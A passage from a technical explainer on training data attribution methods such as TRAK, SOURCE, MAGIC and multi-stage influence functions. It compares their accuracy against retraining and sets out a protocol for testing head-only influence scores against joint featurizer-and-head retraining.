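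Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian. They take random steps around the trained parameters, with a penalty that keeps them nearby, and record the loss on every training and test point. The covariance between a training point's loss and a test point's loss estimates the effect of removing that training point. The steps change all the layers together, so the estimate includes the interactions between layers. On CIFAR-10, the method agreed with retraining about as well as EK-FAC did but took five times as long. On the largest language models they timed, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 queries, though they had no retraining results at that size. On a small language model they retrained, EK-FAC was more accurate.

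### Projected gradients of the whole network

TRAK replaces the network with a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its parameters. In effect this is a head-only calculation with a far larger head, since each featurizer parameter gets its own feature. To make the calculation manageable, TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it from $d$ numbers to $k$. With $\phi_i$ for the shortened gradient, the estimated change in the model's output at a test point is

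$$\Delta f_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{\ell'_i\;\phi_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}D\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Here $\ell'_i$ is the slope of the training point's loss with respect to the model's output, $\Phi$ contains all the shortened gradients, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and $h_i$ is the point's leverage in the linear model. Users normally average the result over several trained models, so the natural target is joint retraining averaged over seeds.

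*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* analyses these steps separately for models with fewer parameters than training points. The leverage formula adds almost no error. Replacing the network with a linear model can add an error as large as the effect, although it preserves which effects are large and which are small. The random projection is riskier because it shrinks a point's influence on itself to about $k/d$ of its original size, but its influence on unrelated points only to $\sqrt{k/d}$, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

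In a simulation with 200 parameters, the 5th percentile of true self-influence was 1.66 times the 95th percentile of true influence on unrelated points. With TRAK, the ratio was 1.42 when $k$ was three quarters of $d$, 0.89 when it was a quarter, and 0.42 when it was a tenth. Real networks have far more parameters than training points, and people project their gradients down to a much smaller fraction of the original dimension, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that TRAK finds the right points in those networks.

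Kreer and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC consistently agreed with retraining better than TRAK did. With $m$ trained models, TRAK needs $m$ gradients for every training and test example, plus the compute to train any models that don't already exist.

### Following the featurizer through training

The methods above use the model at the end of training, even when they average over several models. Unrolled differentiation instead tracks how a slight reduction in one example's weight would have changed every step. Let $s_t$ be the resulting shift in the parameters, per unit of weight removed, before step $t$. With learning rate $\eta_t$ and batch size $B$, ordinary gradient descent gives

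$$s_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,s_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t).$$

The last term is the removed example's missing contribution to the update, and it appears only at steps whose batch contains $z_i$. The first term carries earlier shifts forward. Because $H_t$ has blocks that link the featurizer and the head, a shift in the featurizer at one step changes the head's gradient at the next.

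The formula can be checked on the constant predictor with labels 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the parameter starts at 0 and is trained on all four points at a learning rate of 0.25, it is 2 after one step, or 0.75 if the 10 contributes nothing. The formula gives exactly this change of −1.25. After two steps it gives −1.625, and with further training its estimate settles at −1.5, the value from the influence function.

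SOURCE, a 2024 method, approximates this calculation from a few saved checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one. An example's effect within a segment then has the form of a damped influence score, which SOURCE computes with EK-FAC. Each later segment multiplies that effect by $e^{-\eta K h}$ in a direction with curvature $h$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the segment. Early effects therefore persist mainly in directions with low curvature. SOURCE averages over data orders and doesn't require a converged model. Wang and colleagues also applied ASTRA to SOURCE, and the LDS rose in almost all settings.

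MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom run the calculation backwards, which gives the scores of all training examples for one test point in a single pass:

1. Train the model with a fixed seed and data order, saving enough checkpoints to recover every step.
2. Take the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters.
3. Go back one step, and compute how the weight of each example in that batch affected the test loss through that step.
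4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the parameters before the step, and repeat until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's contributions.

MAGIC estimates the effect of retraining the featurizer and classifier together from the same seed. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of a ResNet-9's CIFAR-10 training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the TRAK and EK-FAC predictions were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's LDS fell as they removed more data, as you would expect from a linear estimate.

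For one test point, MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for the ResNet-9. It also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the featurizer learned in those steps.

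The method can fail on long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter language model from scratch for 30,518 steps. The backward gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, close to chance.

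MAGIC worked much better over short stretches. On a 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues scored only the data used in the 100 steps after a checkpoint, then retrained from that checkpoint without some of that data. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four stretches they tested and at least 0.99 in three. The experiment tests continued joint retraining, but not the removal of data used before the checkpoint.

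The rankings also varied between runs, with a rank correlation of at most 0.09 between runs that used identical data but different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging single-model scores over seeds gives an estimate for new models. But if two runs correlate at 0.09, you would have to average about 40 runs for the result to correlate at 0.9 with the average over all runs.

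### Many test points for fewer backward passes

One MAGIC pass scores every training example for only one test point, so 500 test points need 500 passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by running each one backwards from a weighted combination of test losses. Because differentiation is linear, each pass returns the same weighted combination of the individual scores. An extra forward calculation per pass measures how closely each test point's scores align with the results so far, and the method uses these measurements to estimate the scores for all 500 test points.

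The best choice of combinations depends on the goal. The MAGE algorithm keeps the total squared error in the scores low, while SPELL weights every test point equally and is designed for a high LDS. The table shows the LDS for 500 test points, on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories.

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed |
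|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |

Saving computation this way reduces accuracy a lot. If each pass takes as much computation as 3 to 5 training runs, 50 passes take as much as 150 to 250 runs. With only a few test points to explain, running MAGIC on each would be better.

MAGE is useful when the important test points are the ones most sensitive to the training data. With 500 passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, its LDS was 0.92 on the most sensitive quarter, as good as MAGIC, but 0.35 on the least sensitive quarter. SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59 on the same quarters. The length of a test point's gradient predicted its sensitivity ranking almost perfectly, so you can check how sensitive your test points are before running any passes.

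### Tracing a prediction back to pretraining data

Chen and colleagues' multi-stage influence function estimates how removing a pretraining example would change the featurizer, and how that change would affect the head and the prediction.

With a fixed featurizer, the calculation can start from the test point and use the same vector for every pretraining example, so each score takes only a dot product. The Hessian of the pretraining loss includes the pretraining task's head, which people discard afterwards but which affected how the featurizer learned. For a small CIFAR-10 network, scoring all the pretraining examples took 230 seconds on one GPU.

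If fine-tuning also updates the featurizer, part of the pretraining example's effect disappears. The penalty that Chen and colleagues use to represent this, $\alpha$ times the squared distance from the pretrained parameters, shows how much remains. Ignoring the links between parameters, a shift in the pretrained featurizer survives by a factor of

$$\frac{2\alpha}{h+2\alpha}$$

in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$. With $2\alpha = 0.01$, half the shift survives where $h = 0.01$, but only 1% where $h = 1$. The new data overwrite what they strongly determine and leave the rest.

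Chen and colleagues tested the scores by removing single pretraining examples and measuring the change in total loss over the test set. On CIFAR-10, they pretrained on birds and frogs, then fine-tuned on the other eight classes. The Pearson correlation between the scores and the measured changes was 0.62 with a fixed featurizer and 0.40 with an updated one. On MNIST with a fixed featurizer, it was 0.47, or 0.17 without the Hessians. These are true leave-one-out tests, which are rare for such methods, but because they use total loss, they don't show how well the scores explain an individual prediction.

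For language models, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* makes the same kind of calculation affordable with EK-FAC.

### Checking head-only scores against joint retraining

None of the LDS tests in this section included a head-only score, so they don't show how much accuracy comes from letting the featurizer respond. You can measure that on your own network. Write $\Delta L_i^{\text{head}}$ for the change in test loss from head-only retraining. The error of the head-only score is then

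$$\Delta L_i - \mathcal{I}^{\text{head}} = \big(\Delta L_i - \Delta L_i^{\text{head}}\big) + \big(\Delta L_i^{\text{head}} - \mathcal{I}^{\text{head}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the featurizer's share, measured by retraining. The second is the linearisation error, if the head has converged. For the rare point in the two-parameter example, the brackets are 0.356 and 0.002.

A small version of the test needs about a hundred training runs:

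1. Choose the test points. Then choose 10 training points with high head-only scores and 10 at random. If single points have effects too small to measure, use groups of equal size.
2. Train the network on all the data with five seeds. For each seed, retrain the featurizer and head together without each point or group, keeping the same initialisation and the same order for the remaining examples. This takes $5\times21 = 105$ runs.
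3. In each of the five full models, freeze the featurizer and train the head to convergence. Compute the head-only scores, then refit the head without each point or group.
4. Average the three quantities over the seeds, and report the standard error of each bracket.

The random points are there to catch effects that the head-only score misses. Feldman and Zhang retrained whole networks on CIFAR-100 and found that 36% of the training images passed their memorisation threshold, so 10 random images would include three or four of these on average. If such images are much rarer in your data, it helps to add some with a high training loss. It also helps to pick the high-scoring points with a separate model, because some scores are high by chance and would otherwise look too large in the comparison.

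Removing groups doesn't bias the estimate of the featurizer's share, since both kinds of retraining leave out the same examples, but the result applies to groups rather than single points. Removing random groups also shows how much of the damage comes from having less data. Lee and colleagues used such a control when they deleted all the worked examples from their training text. Their model then solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

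If the standard errors are too large to distinguish the brackets from zero, more seeds are needed. Additional test points require little extra compute, because each retrained model gives the change in loss for all of them. Rank correlations will be rough, with a standard error of about 0.23 for 20 points.

If joint effects are consistently about five times the head-only ones, the head-only scores can rank training points but not estimate the size of each effect. If some of the randomly chosen points have large joint effects and tiny head-only ones, even the ranking is unreliable. For a model too big to retrain, you can run the joint comparison from a late checkpoint, but the featurizer will keep much of what it learned from the removed example, so a small difference there is only weak evidence that the head-only scores are reliable.

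Without a test of this kind, a report should state what was held fixed. A head-only score can support the claim that refitting the head without an example, with the featurizer held fixed, would raise the test loss by about 0.02. It can support the same claim about removing the example from the training data only if the featurizer was trained on other data. Similarly, a ranking should be described as listing "the examples with the highest head-only scores" rather than "the most influential training examples".
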